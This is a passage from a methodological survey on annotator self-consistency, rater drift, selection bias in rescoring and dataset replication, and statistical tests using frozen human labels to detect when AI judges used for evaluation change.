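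The researchers report high stability because no repeated rating moved by more than one point. Different people's ratings were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time, so people clearly agreed with themselves more than with others. But the repeated ratings were exactly the same in only 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. These rates of 67% to 79% are about the same as in the two-week studies, even though only minutes had passed. An exact match is harder with five options than with two, and with 24 repeats each rate could be off by nearly 20 percentage points. Still, anyone who uses stored ratings as a baseline needs to decide in advance whether a one-point difference counts as a change.

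### Annotators who change as they practice

An annotator may also change an answer because they have got better at the task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied this with 25 people who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

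Self-agreement was low, with an average alpha of 0.442, but it was higher than agreement between annotators, which was 0.319 in the first round and 0.327 in the second. The experts were more consistent with themselves than the other annotators were, at 0.514 compared with 0.394. On average, annotators kept 65% of the technique labels they had first given.

Some of the changes were systematic. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but their distribution across techniques did. Labels for the technique "Liking" fell by 25%, while those for "Labeling" rose by 46%. Markiewicz and colleagues think that annotators were replacing broad, intuitive categories with more specific ones. Checking only the total would have missed this shift. Comparing the two sets of labels would have revealed a change of standards, but not whether it was an improvement.

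To find out whether the later labels were better, the researchers trained or prompted language models with each set and tested them on the dialogues from the middle of the project. The later labels gave slightly better results every time. With 30 examples in the prompt, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 with the earlier labels and 0.536 with the later ones on a measure of overlap with the annotators' labels. This is weak evidence of better quality, because the same people had labeled the test dialogues after their first week, and the later examples may have matched them only because they reflected the same habits.

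Between the rounds, the annotators gained practice, but they also attended a session after the first week where the researchers answered questions and cleared up technical misunderstandings. The researchers used no dialogues as examples, to avoid influencing particular judgments, but clearer instructions can change labels as much as experience can.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective various texts were, then scored some of them again. They agreed with each other more the second time. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either person's second scores correlated with their own first ones. Abercrombie and colleagues expected it to be rare for people to agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers.

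Part of this result arises because the researchers deliberately included texts whose first scores had differed by more than 50 points. When two scores are that far apart, at least one is probably unusual for the person who gave it, and that person's second score will tend to be less extreme. The annotators did change their scores most on the texts where they had first disagreed most. Agreement was therefore likely to rise even if neither person had learned anything, but practice or a better grasp of the scale may have added to the rise.

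### Longer intervals

Few studies follow annotators for more than a few weeks. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert read three Sumerian myths three times each, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert divided each myth into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption".

| Myth | Kappa for segment boundaries | Kappa for labels |
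|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The reader divided the text in similar places each time but gave the segments different labels. The reader had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason. But the scheme named the categories without defining them, and neighboring stages of a story are easy to confuse. In the Gudea text, 60% of the passages that changed label took the label of the passage before or after, compared with 25% expected by chance. In two of the myths, the reader often assigned the same functions in much the same order but started them one step earlier or later.

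Shvets argues that elapsed time can't explain the gap in consistency between boundaries and labels because both come from the same readings, but memory of a label could fade faster than a sense of where an episode begins. Shvets proposes repeating the task after a short interval, which would help to settle this. Shvets also ran three AI models on the myths, and their labels were more consistent than the human reader's, with kappas between 0.50 and 0.85. But the models' runs were almost simultaneous, and a single reader can't show how people in general behave. The study does suggest that marking where a part ends may give a steadier baseline than classifying it.

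The time between labels can also appear to cause disagreement between different people. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports a kappa of 0.98 for the 901 Setswana tweets that all three annotators labeled within a minute of one another, 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labeled more than a day apart, and 0.80 for those in between. Nobody labeled a tweet twice, so these figures measure agreement between people and can't show that anyone's judgment changed.

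The lower agreement in later batches may not be an effect of time. The annotators labeled the early batches close together and the late ones far apart, with an average gap of more than 20 days in the last batch. But the later batches also coincided with the end of term, when the annotators, who were students, had deadlines and tests. Two of the three had also begun to give the same label many times in a row. Either the workload or the repetitive labeling could have lowered agreement on its own.

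The near-perfect agreement is also suspicious. The annotators could not see one another's labels, but all three reached the same tweet within a minute more than 900 times, so they were probably working side by side and may have talked about the tweets. A fair test would randomly assign tweets to short and long gaps within the same batch.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the ratings developers use to train AI models often don't reflect a view that the rater holds, although the comparisons so far have assumed that they do, more or less accurately. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Converse called these answers "non-attitudes" because people had no opinion but answered anyway.

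Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Constructed preferences carry some information. If a person would choose one answer over another 75% of the time, a developer can reasonably train a model on that weak preference. Answers can also vary because the rater misunderstood the task or has a real opinion that has not yet settled. The researchers recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, rewording questions that produce constructed preferences, fixing faulty tasks and keeping genuine preferences.

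Repeated items can help distinguish a rater's inconsistency from differences in values between raters, but they can't detect raters who consistently interpret a question differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will have high self-agreement, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

The PRISM dataset happens to include cases in which one person rated the same AI response to the same prompt more than once. One rater gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misunderstandings of the task and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

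These 44 cases can't show how often people change their ratings, because the researchers selected them because the ratings had changed. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers found that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but they had defined non-attitudes as answers about content that gives people no basis for a preference.

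Careless raters could produce the same inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and subject matter. Carelessness alone is therefore unlikely to explain them, but a person can pass a few obvious checks and still rush through the rest of the task.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so "inconsistent" here means giving different scores to similar prompts. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

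Similar prompts test a rater's consistency less directly than repeated ones. The researchers analyzed seven pairs of similar prompts in detail and judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some difference in scores was appropriate. On the other three pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. That figure reflects both sensitivity to wording and the inconsistency raters would show if they saw the same prompt twice.

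Most of the flipped verdicts went in the same direction. Raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm scores that averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. The scale may account for some of this. A rater who gives every prompt at least 90 points can never differ by 15 points between two prompts and will always appear consistent, while a rater who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Removing any group of raters would also flip some close votes, so the 18.6% should be compared with the share that flips when the same number of raters is removed at random. If the scale does make strict raters appear more consistent, a baseline built only from consistent raters would be stricter than the full panel, and the full panel's later verdicts would seem to have become more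 lenient even if no one had changed their mind.

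## Telling random variation from a real change in judgment

When a person's verdicts differ between two readings, the person may have changed standards or may be wavering. Wavering produces random variation, in which verdicts change in both directions and the changes cancel out over many items. A change of standards produces a shift, a net change in one direction beyond what random variation would produce. Self-agreement can't tell the two apart, as a simple model of a judge shows.

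### The simplest model of a judge

Suppose a judge answers yes or no to an item and says yes with probability $p$ every time, whatever the earlier answer was. Two readings match if both are yes, which has probability $p^2$, or if both are no, which has probability $(1-p)^2$:

$$P(\text{match}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An annotator who has an 85% chance of answering yes to an item and a 15% chance of answering no will give the same answer twice 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). People who relabeled contested items after a few weeks repeated about 74% of their answers, as one would expect if their leanings had not changed.

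The formula never gives less than 50%, which is its value for a judge equally likely to choose either label. Random variation therefore can't explain the annotator who repeated only 20% of their hate speech labels.

Self-agreement above 50% is much less informative, because different kinds of judge can produce the same figure. A judge who leans 85 to 15 on every item agrees with themselves as often as one who guesses on 51% of the items and always gives the same answer on the rest. The model also leaves out memory, which makes people repeat themselves, and mood, which can make a judge strict about everything one day and lenient the next.

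### A thousand cases judged twice

Now suppose the judge reads 1,000 cases, of which 200 are clearly harmful, 200 are borderline and 600 are fine. The judge flags the harmful ones, then repeats the task a year later with exactly the same tendencies. The table gives the average result.

| Cases | Number | Chance of a flag | Flags at each reading | Flagged, then cleared | Cleared, then flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
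| Clearly harmful | 200 | 95% | 190 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Borderline | 200 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Fine | 600 | 5% | 30 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 320 | 88 | 88 |

The judge flags 320 cases each time, but 88 of those flagged the first time are replaced by 88 others the second time. Self-agreement is 82.4% and kappa is about 0.60. The reversals include 88 apparent signs of growing leniency and 88 of growing strictness.

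Next, suppose the judge's standards really change, so that the chance of flagging a borderline case falls from 50% to 40%. The second reading produces 300 flags. The judge clears 98 cases that were flagged before and flags 78 that were cleared before. That makes 176 reversals, the same number as the unchanged judge produced, so self-agreement is still 82.4%.

This happens because a verdict that starts as a coin toss matches any later verdict half the time. Even if the judge stopped flagging borderline cases, there would still be 176 reversals, 138 in one direction and 38 in the other. The totals match exactly only because the borderline cases start at 50%, but they are close for other starting points. If the flagging rate fell from 60% to 40%, agreement on those cases would be 48%, compared with 52% if the rate had stayed at 60%.

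A shift in judgment shows up only in the net direction of the reversals, and here the net change is 20 cases. For an unchanged judge, the net change between two readings averages zero, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected number of reversals, $\sqrt{176} \approx 13.3$. A net change of 20 or more in either direction would therefore occur about one time in seven with no shift. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, likewise ignores the verdicts that match and tests whether the reversals are more lopsided than chance would explain.

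A sample of about 3,500 cases with the same mix would give an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level. If all the cases were borderline, about 400 would be enough. The 800 clear cases in the example only add noise, because their 76 reversals carry no information about the shift. But someone has to decide which cases are borderline, and using the judge's own earlier verdicts to choose them causes a different problem.

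### Rejudging only the flagged cases

To save work, an auditor might ask the judge to reread only the 320 flagged cases rather than all 1,000. A judge whose standards haven't changed confirms 232 of them and clears the other 88, more than a quarter, so it seems to have become more lenient. If the auditor had chosen the 680 cleared cases instead, the same judge would have flagged 88 of them and seemed stricter.

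The flagged pile includes 30 fine cases that the judge flagged by accident and 100 borderline cases that could have gone either way. On a second reading, the judge clears nearly all of the fine cases and half of the borderline ones. Nobody rereads the unflagged pile, which contains similar borderline cases that the judge happened to clear the first time.

The number of confirmed flags should therefore be compared with 232, not 320. If the borderline rate has fallen to 40%, the judge confirms 222 flags on average. In this example, the change in standards accounts for 10 of the 98 lost confirmations, and the choice of cases accounts for the other 88.

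### How selection lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2

The same effect misled researchers about image classifiers. ImageNetV2 was meant to be a fresh test set as hard as ImageNet's validation set, but models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of that drop to how its images were chosen.

The team had collected many candidate photographs from Flickr and measured each one's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that the photograph showed the object in its label. They did the same for some of ImageNet's own images, then picked candidates so that the two distributions matched. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new goldfish images would come from candidates in that range.

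With only about ten workers per image, each measurement was noisy. The errors were as likely to be high as low, but they did not cancel out, because the two collections differed. Write $s$ for the share of all workers who would select an image and $\hat{s}$ for the share among the few who saw it. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{p(s)\,p(\hat{s} \mid s)}{p(\hat{s})}$$

where $p(s)$ describes how common images of each quality are in the collection. The Flickr pool had many poor matches, so a Flickr image that scored 0.75 was more likely to be a worse image that got lucky. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection, so one that scored 0.75 was more likely to be a better image that got unlucky. Pairing the two gave ImageNetV2 the harder image.

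Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that landed heads each time, about one in 1,000. Nobody can tell these from the rigged coins by analyzing the recorded flips, but flipping the coins again would show the difference.

They also worked out how fast the bias shrinks as more workers see each image. If simple curves describe the quality of the two collections, the new dataset is a mixture in which a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ is distributed as intended and the rest is distributed like the raw pool. Here $n$ is the number of workers per image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the curves. With both set to 2, as in one of their illustrations, the share distributed as intended is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40, and some bias remains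 for any finite number of workers.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers look at each image in ImageNetV2 and in part of ImageNet, with the two sets mixed together so that workers couldn't tell which was which.

| Average selection frequency | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured when ImageNetV2 was built | 71% | 73% |
| Measured again by Engstrom and colleagues | 85.2% | 80.7% |

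On re-annotation, ImageNetV2 went from leading ImageNet by two points to trailing it by almost five. Both averages also rose, which the researchers attributed to better pay and stricter screening of workers, the same changes that altered the judgments of the Amazon reviews. The gap between the two datasets is safer evidence than the rise, because the same workers judged both under the same conditions.

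The new workers might still have differed from the old ones in some way that favored ImageNet. So the researchers went back to the original team's raw answers. They repeated the selection using the answers of five workers per candidate image and set the other workers' answers aside. The chosen images scored two to three points lower with the held-out workers. Selecting with five workers instead of ten also widened the models' accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected under this explanation.

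The models that Engstrom and colleagues tested were on average 11.7 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet on the new 40-worker measurements cut the drop to 5.7 points. Those measurements were still a little noisy, so the researchers tried two corrections. The jackknife, which recalculates the result with one worker left out at a time and uses the differences to estimate the remaining bias, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting a curve to the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, or about 30% of the original drop.

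Part of the remaining 3.6 points may also be bias. The corrections assume that workers are interchangeable, although some accept nearly everything and others very little. Workers' criteria may also have changed in the years between the two datasets. ImageNet's images would then have been selected under both the old and new criteria, and ImageNetV2's under only the new ones, which would make ImageNet's images easier. Engstrom and colleagues had no data that could separate this from the other explanations.

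### Rescoring old exam answers

Testing organizations have dealt with this problem for longer. They often reuse written-answer questions, and to compare students across years, they need to know whether the new raters score as the old ones did. The usual check is to have the new raters rescore a sample of old answers. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the rate of exact agreement and the standard test for a change in the average score can both mislead, because their results depend on which old answers are in the sample.

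Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which each answer is scored 1 or 2 and the new raters give each score half the time, whatever the old score was. The raters behave the same way in every sample, but whether they seem to have changed depends on the mix of old scores. If the sample has 50 old 1s and 50 old 2s, the average stays at 1.5 and nothing seems to have changed. With ten old 1s and 90 old 2s, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the raters look stricter. With 80 old 1s and 20 old 2s, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they look more lenient.

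Correcting for chance does not help. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) examines kappa for an unchanged scoring process in which answers first marked right are marked right again 90% of the time, and answers first marked wrong are marked wrong again 60% of the time. The table shows three samples of old answers, with agreement rates and odds ratios calculated from the paper's tables.

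| Share of the sample first marked right | Exact agreement | Kappa | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 0.525 | 13.5 |
| 80%, as in the original exam | 84% | 0.50 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 | 13.5 |

As the share of right answers grows, exact agreement rises and kappa falls, even though the scoring stays the same. An auditor could report an improvement or a decline from the same sample by choosing the measure. The odds ratio does not depend on the sample. It divides the odds that a rater marks an answer right if it was marked right before by the odds if it was marked wrong before. However, it would stay the same if raters became more lenient by the same factor on both kinds of answer. McClellan and colleagues also say it is unclear how to apply the ratio when there are more than two scores.

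A bad sample can also hide a real change in scoring. McClellan and colleagues report that the 2022 study found cases where the scoring had changed but the sample gave almost no chance of detecting it.

One remedy is to sample old answers in proportion to how often each score originally occurred. Donoghue and Sgammato simulated thousands of combinations of question difficulty, sample size and other conditions. When scoring had not changed, the usual tests produced false alarms at about the intended rate for proportional samples, but at a "grossly inflated" rate for samples with equal numbers of each score. However, a proportional sample may contain hardly any answers with a rare score, and examiners need some of those to see what raters are getting wrong. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American survey of what students know, therefore uses a mixture of the two designs,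 but in the simulations such a mixture also produced too many false alarms.

Donoghue and Sgammato recommend using the scores from a second rater, who usually scored some of the answers on the first occasion as a check. The method groups answers by the first score they received, compares the second rater's scores with the new raters' scores within each group, and combines the results. In the simulations, it gave false alarms about 2% of the time whichever sampling design was used. The best version detected 79% of the simulated changes on average, but it did much worse with samples of only 50 answers.

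In the example of the 1,000 cases, this means having the judge read everything twice at the start. The auditor would then know that only about 232 of the 320 flagged cases are flagged again on a second reading, and would not be alarmed to see the same number a year later. The second exam score, however, comes from a different rater in the same pool, so it shows how much verdicts vary within the pool. To check whether one person's judgment has changed, that same person has to do the second reading.

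Donoghue and colleagues also considered reweighting the rescored sample to match the original mix of scores. This makes the agreement rate and the test statistic correct on average, but their spread can still be wrong, so the usual significance tests may not be valid. They note that the same problems arise whenever one group of raters or an automated scoring system judges a sample of work that another has already scored. This includes an AI judge rescoring a selection of items that have stored human verdicts.

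Real drift in exam scoring can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes research from 2019 in which essay raters became slightly stricter on some writing traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. scores exams, so it has an interest in this finding. The total may also be small because larger drifts on separate traits partly canceled out.

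### A test with hidden repeats

An annotation project can check for random variation and drift by repeating earlier items without telling the annotators. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as common in computational linguistics papers since 2019. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase, in two batches of 500 on different days, without knowing which papers they came from. They marked each use as annoying, legitimate, unsure or too garbled to read. In each batch, 40 items from early in an annotator's order were repeated later under new identifiers.

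| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats that kept their label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| 2026 uses called annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| 2026 uses called annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The two annotators agreed with their own earlier labels 76% and 84% of the time, and most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator's changes into and out of "annoying" nearly balanced, as expected from random variation. McNemar's test showed no sign of a shift for either annotator, with p-values of 1 and 0.5.

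These tests had little chance of detecting a real change in judgment. The second annotator made only two changes, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.5 and the test could not have found a significant change. With seven changes, all seven would have had to go in the same direction to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. "Annoying" was a rare label, and 80 repeats contain too few such items to conclude much about it.

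The repeats also could not reveal the largest change in the data, because no item was labeled in both batches. The second annotator's rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. If the annotator's standards had not changed, chance differences in which papers were sampled would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The researchers had analyzed the first batch before the second was labeled, which may have led the annotator to notice more. Both annotators also expected recent papers to annoy them more.

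A third set, labeled later, complicates that explanation. The second annotator called 5.0% of a new sample of 2026 uses annoying, back to the level of the first batch, while the first annotator's rate rose to 17.9%. The comparison is loose because these were different items, mixed with uses from AI-written papers. But the result is consistent with an annotator's strictness varying between sessions without a lasting trend.

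Such movement makes the calculation for the 1,000 cases too optimistic, because it treats each verdict as independent. If a judge is stricter than usual for a whole session, many verdicts change together, and the lopsided reversals can produce a significant result on McNemar's test even though the strictness is temporary. Adding more items from the same session does not help. Repeating the same hidden items over several days would show how much the judge's strictness varies when nothing has changed, and a later difference would have to exceed that variation to indicate a real change.

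Annotators' own impressions are a poor substitute for such checks. The first annotator felt that the phrase was becoming more annoying as the work went on, but their rate of "annoying" labels in successive fifths of the pool was 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8%.

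## Frozen human verdicts as a reference for detecting change

Scores can fall because the work got worse or because the judge got stricter. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) describe this problem with an AI agent that conducts job interviews. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second, who was 0.79 standard deviations stricter, joined in May. The average score then stopped rising, although the agent was still improving. After adjustment for each reviewer's strictness, scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

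They could make this adjustment because both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, but it assumes that each reviewer's standards stayed constant. If both had become stricter by the same amount, their scores would look the same as if the agent had got worse.

Stored labels remove the need for this assumption. An auditor keeps a fixed set of items with human labels and has the judge rescore the items from time to time. Because the items and labels stay the same, any change in how closely the judge matches the labels means the judge has changed. This matters for AI judges too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same.

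### An anchor set and a running test

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a monitoring method on this idea. It is meant for a company that uses AI judges to score its AI product's answers. A cheap judge scores every answer, a stronger one scores a sample, and an alarm goes off when the scores fall. But the strong judge usually runs on another company's servers, and that company can change it without notice. Li's method works out which of the two has changed:

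1. Before monitoring starts, set aside items that people have already scored. These form the anchor set. Li's main experiments used 200.
2. During monitoring, draw one anchor at random after every fifth answer and have the current judge score it.
3. Compute the gap between the judge's score $y(a)$ and the human label $h(a)$ for that anchor $a$, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$g = \frac{y(a) - h(a) + 1}{2}$$

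4. Compare $g$ with its starting value $q_0$, the average gap of the original judge over the whole anchor set. A gap of 0.5 means that judge and label match, and a lower gap means that the judge was harsher than the label.
5. Keep a running score that starts at 1, and multiply it by $1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$ after each anchor. This score grows if the judge becomes harsher. A second one uses $g - q_0$ and grows if the judge becomes more lenient. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the steps and depends only on earlier anchors.
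6. Sound the judge alarm when any running score reaches $2R/\alpha$. Here $R$ is the number of qualities that the judge rates, such as helpfulness and correctness, each with its own pair of running scores, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

If the judge has not changed, $g$ equals $q_0$ on average, so each step multiplies the running score by 1 on average and the score does not tend to grow. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, such a score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Li's first dataset had five qualities and therefore ten running scores, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%. Because this limit covers the whole monitoring period, the auditor can check the scores after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm.

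Suppose the judge matched every label at first and then began to score every anchor 0.2 too low. The gap would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor would multiply the running score by 1.1, so the score would pass 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 answers. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so detection usually takes longer.

A similar running test tracks the product's scores. If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is that nothing changed. If only the product alarm sounds, the verdict is that the product changed. The verdict is "judge" if the judge alarm sounds alone, first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm. The waiting period is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, which can set off the product alarm first. A change in the product can set off only the product alarm, because it doesn't affect the anchors.

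### Two real judge changes

Li simulated 60 runs of 1,200 answers for each experiment and introduced a change after the 300th answer. The first change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose average scores were up to 0.07 higher. The method detected the replacement in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers later, and never attributed it to the product. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the replacement in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 answers, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

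Li acknowledges that the perfect record in assigning blame was partly guaranteed, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge raised them.

The second change was a harder test. Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. This lowered the average score on four of the five qualities, by 0.04 to 0.15. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the product in the other ten. The number of wrong attributions rose to 29 when the waiting period was 50. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores more, the method made no mistakes with the longer period.

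In half of those 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because the product's scores are unreliable until the judge has a new baseline. But a team that took the verdict to mean that only the judge had changed would have missed a real drop in quality in 53 runs.

Frozen labels also don't help if the judge rescores them too rarely. When Li simulated a larger drop in the judge's scores, the method with 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 answers wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and one rescoring every five answers, it never made this error.

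Li compared the method with the test that companies commonly use, which runs after every new anchor and checks at the 5% level whether the average gap of recent anchors differs from the starting value. The common test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for Li's test, because each check has a small chance of a false alarm and a stream includes up to 240 checks.

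Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what people do about them. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), supervisors once used a limit that flagged about 15% of acceptable differences between new scores and old ones, according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). When a difference was flagged, raters stopped scoring while a trainer investigated, which is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product that has nothing wrong with it.

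### The judge that repeated itself perfectly

Li's simulations left out possible variation between a judge's repeated scores of the same item. Each model scored every item once, and Li stored and replayed those scores, so an unchanged judge that "rescored" an anchor always returned the same score.

LLM judges can score the same text differently each time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each. Between 38% and 100% of the variation among a model's repeated scores came from its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The averages were much steadier, and lowering the temperature to zero changed no model's average by more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

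Random variation around a steady average would therefore not set off many of Li's alarms by itself. But it does make the starting value $q_0$ an estimate, and Li's limit on false alarms assumes that $q_0$ is exact. A test that runs indefinitely will eventually detect any difference, including a small error in $q_0$. Having the original judge score the whole anchor set several times would reduce that error.

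### Why the labels need not be right

Write $y_0$ for the original judge's score and $y_1$ for the later judge's score. The difference between their distances from the label is

$$[y_1(a) - h(a)] - [y_0(a) - h(a)] = y_1(a) - y_0(a)$$

An error in a frozen label doesn't affect the measured change. If someone labeled an anchor too generously, the judge will seem too harsh by the same amount at the start and at the end, so the error cancels out. The same holds if all the labels are too generous. The test measures how much the gap between the judge and the labels changed, not how large it was to begin with.

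Sunkavalli's essays came from practice websites, and each had one set of scores with no record of who gave them. The strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, whether measured against those scores or against the average of the models.

Poor labels make the gaps vary more from anchor to anchor, so the auditor needs more anchors to detect the same shift. They also make the size of the gap hard to interpret, which matters if the auditor wants to correct a judge as well as notice that it has changed.

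The reference only has to stay constant, so it can also be a model. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) compares human reviews of 32,638 papers submitted to a machine learning conference between 2018 and 2025 with machine reviews, all produced by one model family with one prompt over three months in 2025. In 2018, human reviewers scored papers 0.142 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of long, non-technical words in the abstract. By 2025, this bonus had disappeared (−0.015). The model's bonus was 0.080 for the 2018 papers and 0.082 for the 2025 papers, which suggests that the reviewers changed and not the papers.

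Zheng states that the design cannot show whether the reviewers improved. They may have been right to stop rewarding elaborate wording once language models made it easy to produce. In that case, the machine is still a useful reference because it stays constant, but it judges worse than the reviewers because it still rewards the wording.

### A better judge that agrees less

The same limit applies to stored human labels. Suppose 60 of 1,000 anchor labels are wrong and the first judge repeats all 60 errors. This can happen when a judge has learned from labels made in the same way, as some ImageNet classifiers did. A later judge corrects 40 of the 60 but makes 20 new mistakes on other anchors.

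| Anchors | Number | First judge | Later judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right, both judges agree with it | 920 | Right | Right |
| Label right, later judge departs from it | 20 | Right | Wrong |
| Label wrong, later judge corrects it | 40 | Wrong | Right |
| Label wrong, both judges repeat it | 20 | Wrong | Wrong |

Agreement with the labels falls from 100% to 94%, while accuracy rises from 94% to 96%. An auditor who sees only agreement would conclude that the judge got worse.

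The auditor could have experts look at the 60 anchors where the later judge disagrees with the label. If the experts are right about all of them, they will find 40 corrections and 20 mistakes, so the later judge is two percentage points more accurate. The auditor doesn't need to check the other 940 to compare the judges, because both gave the same answer on those. But 20 of those shared answers are wrong, so without checking them the auditor won't know that the accuracies are 94% and 96%.

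Li's gap can fail to show this change at all, because it averages movements in both directions. If 30 of the 60 verdicts moved from "acceptable" to "harmful" and 30 moved the other way, the average gap would stay the same. Similarly, in Li's data, the newer Gemini model's correctness scores were only 0.008 lower on average but differed from the old model's on 30% of the items. Some of those differences are probably ordinary inconsistency, since each model scored each item once.

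Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give real examples of judges that improved while their scores shifted. They took three open models and a newer version of each, and had all six score machine learning research proposals. The 48 anchors included 12 proposals without known flaws and 12 with flaws that human reviewers had confirmed. The table gives shifts in standard deviations, and separation measures how far apart a judge scored the sound and flawed anchors.

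| New version | Shift on the anchors | Shift on other proposals | Separation, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The average score changed for all three models. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma were better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, and their averages changed because they corrected earlier mistakes. The old Qwen had scored sound proposals too low, and the old Gemma had scored flawed ones too high. The new Mistral became useless for this task, giving 93% of the 300 other proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, so someone who read its comments might not have noticed the problem.

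The separations are rough estimates because there are only 12 sound and 12 flawed anchors. The Gemma row also shows that anchors can exaggerate a shift. An anchor set with many clearly flawed proposals gives the most weight to the cases the old version got wrong, and the shift on the other proposals was too small to distinguish from zero.

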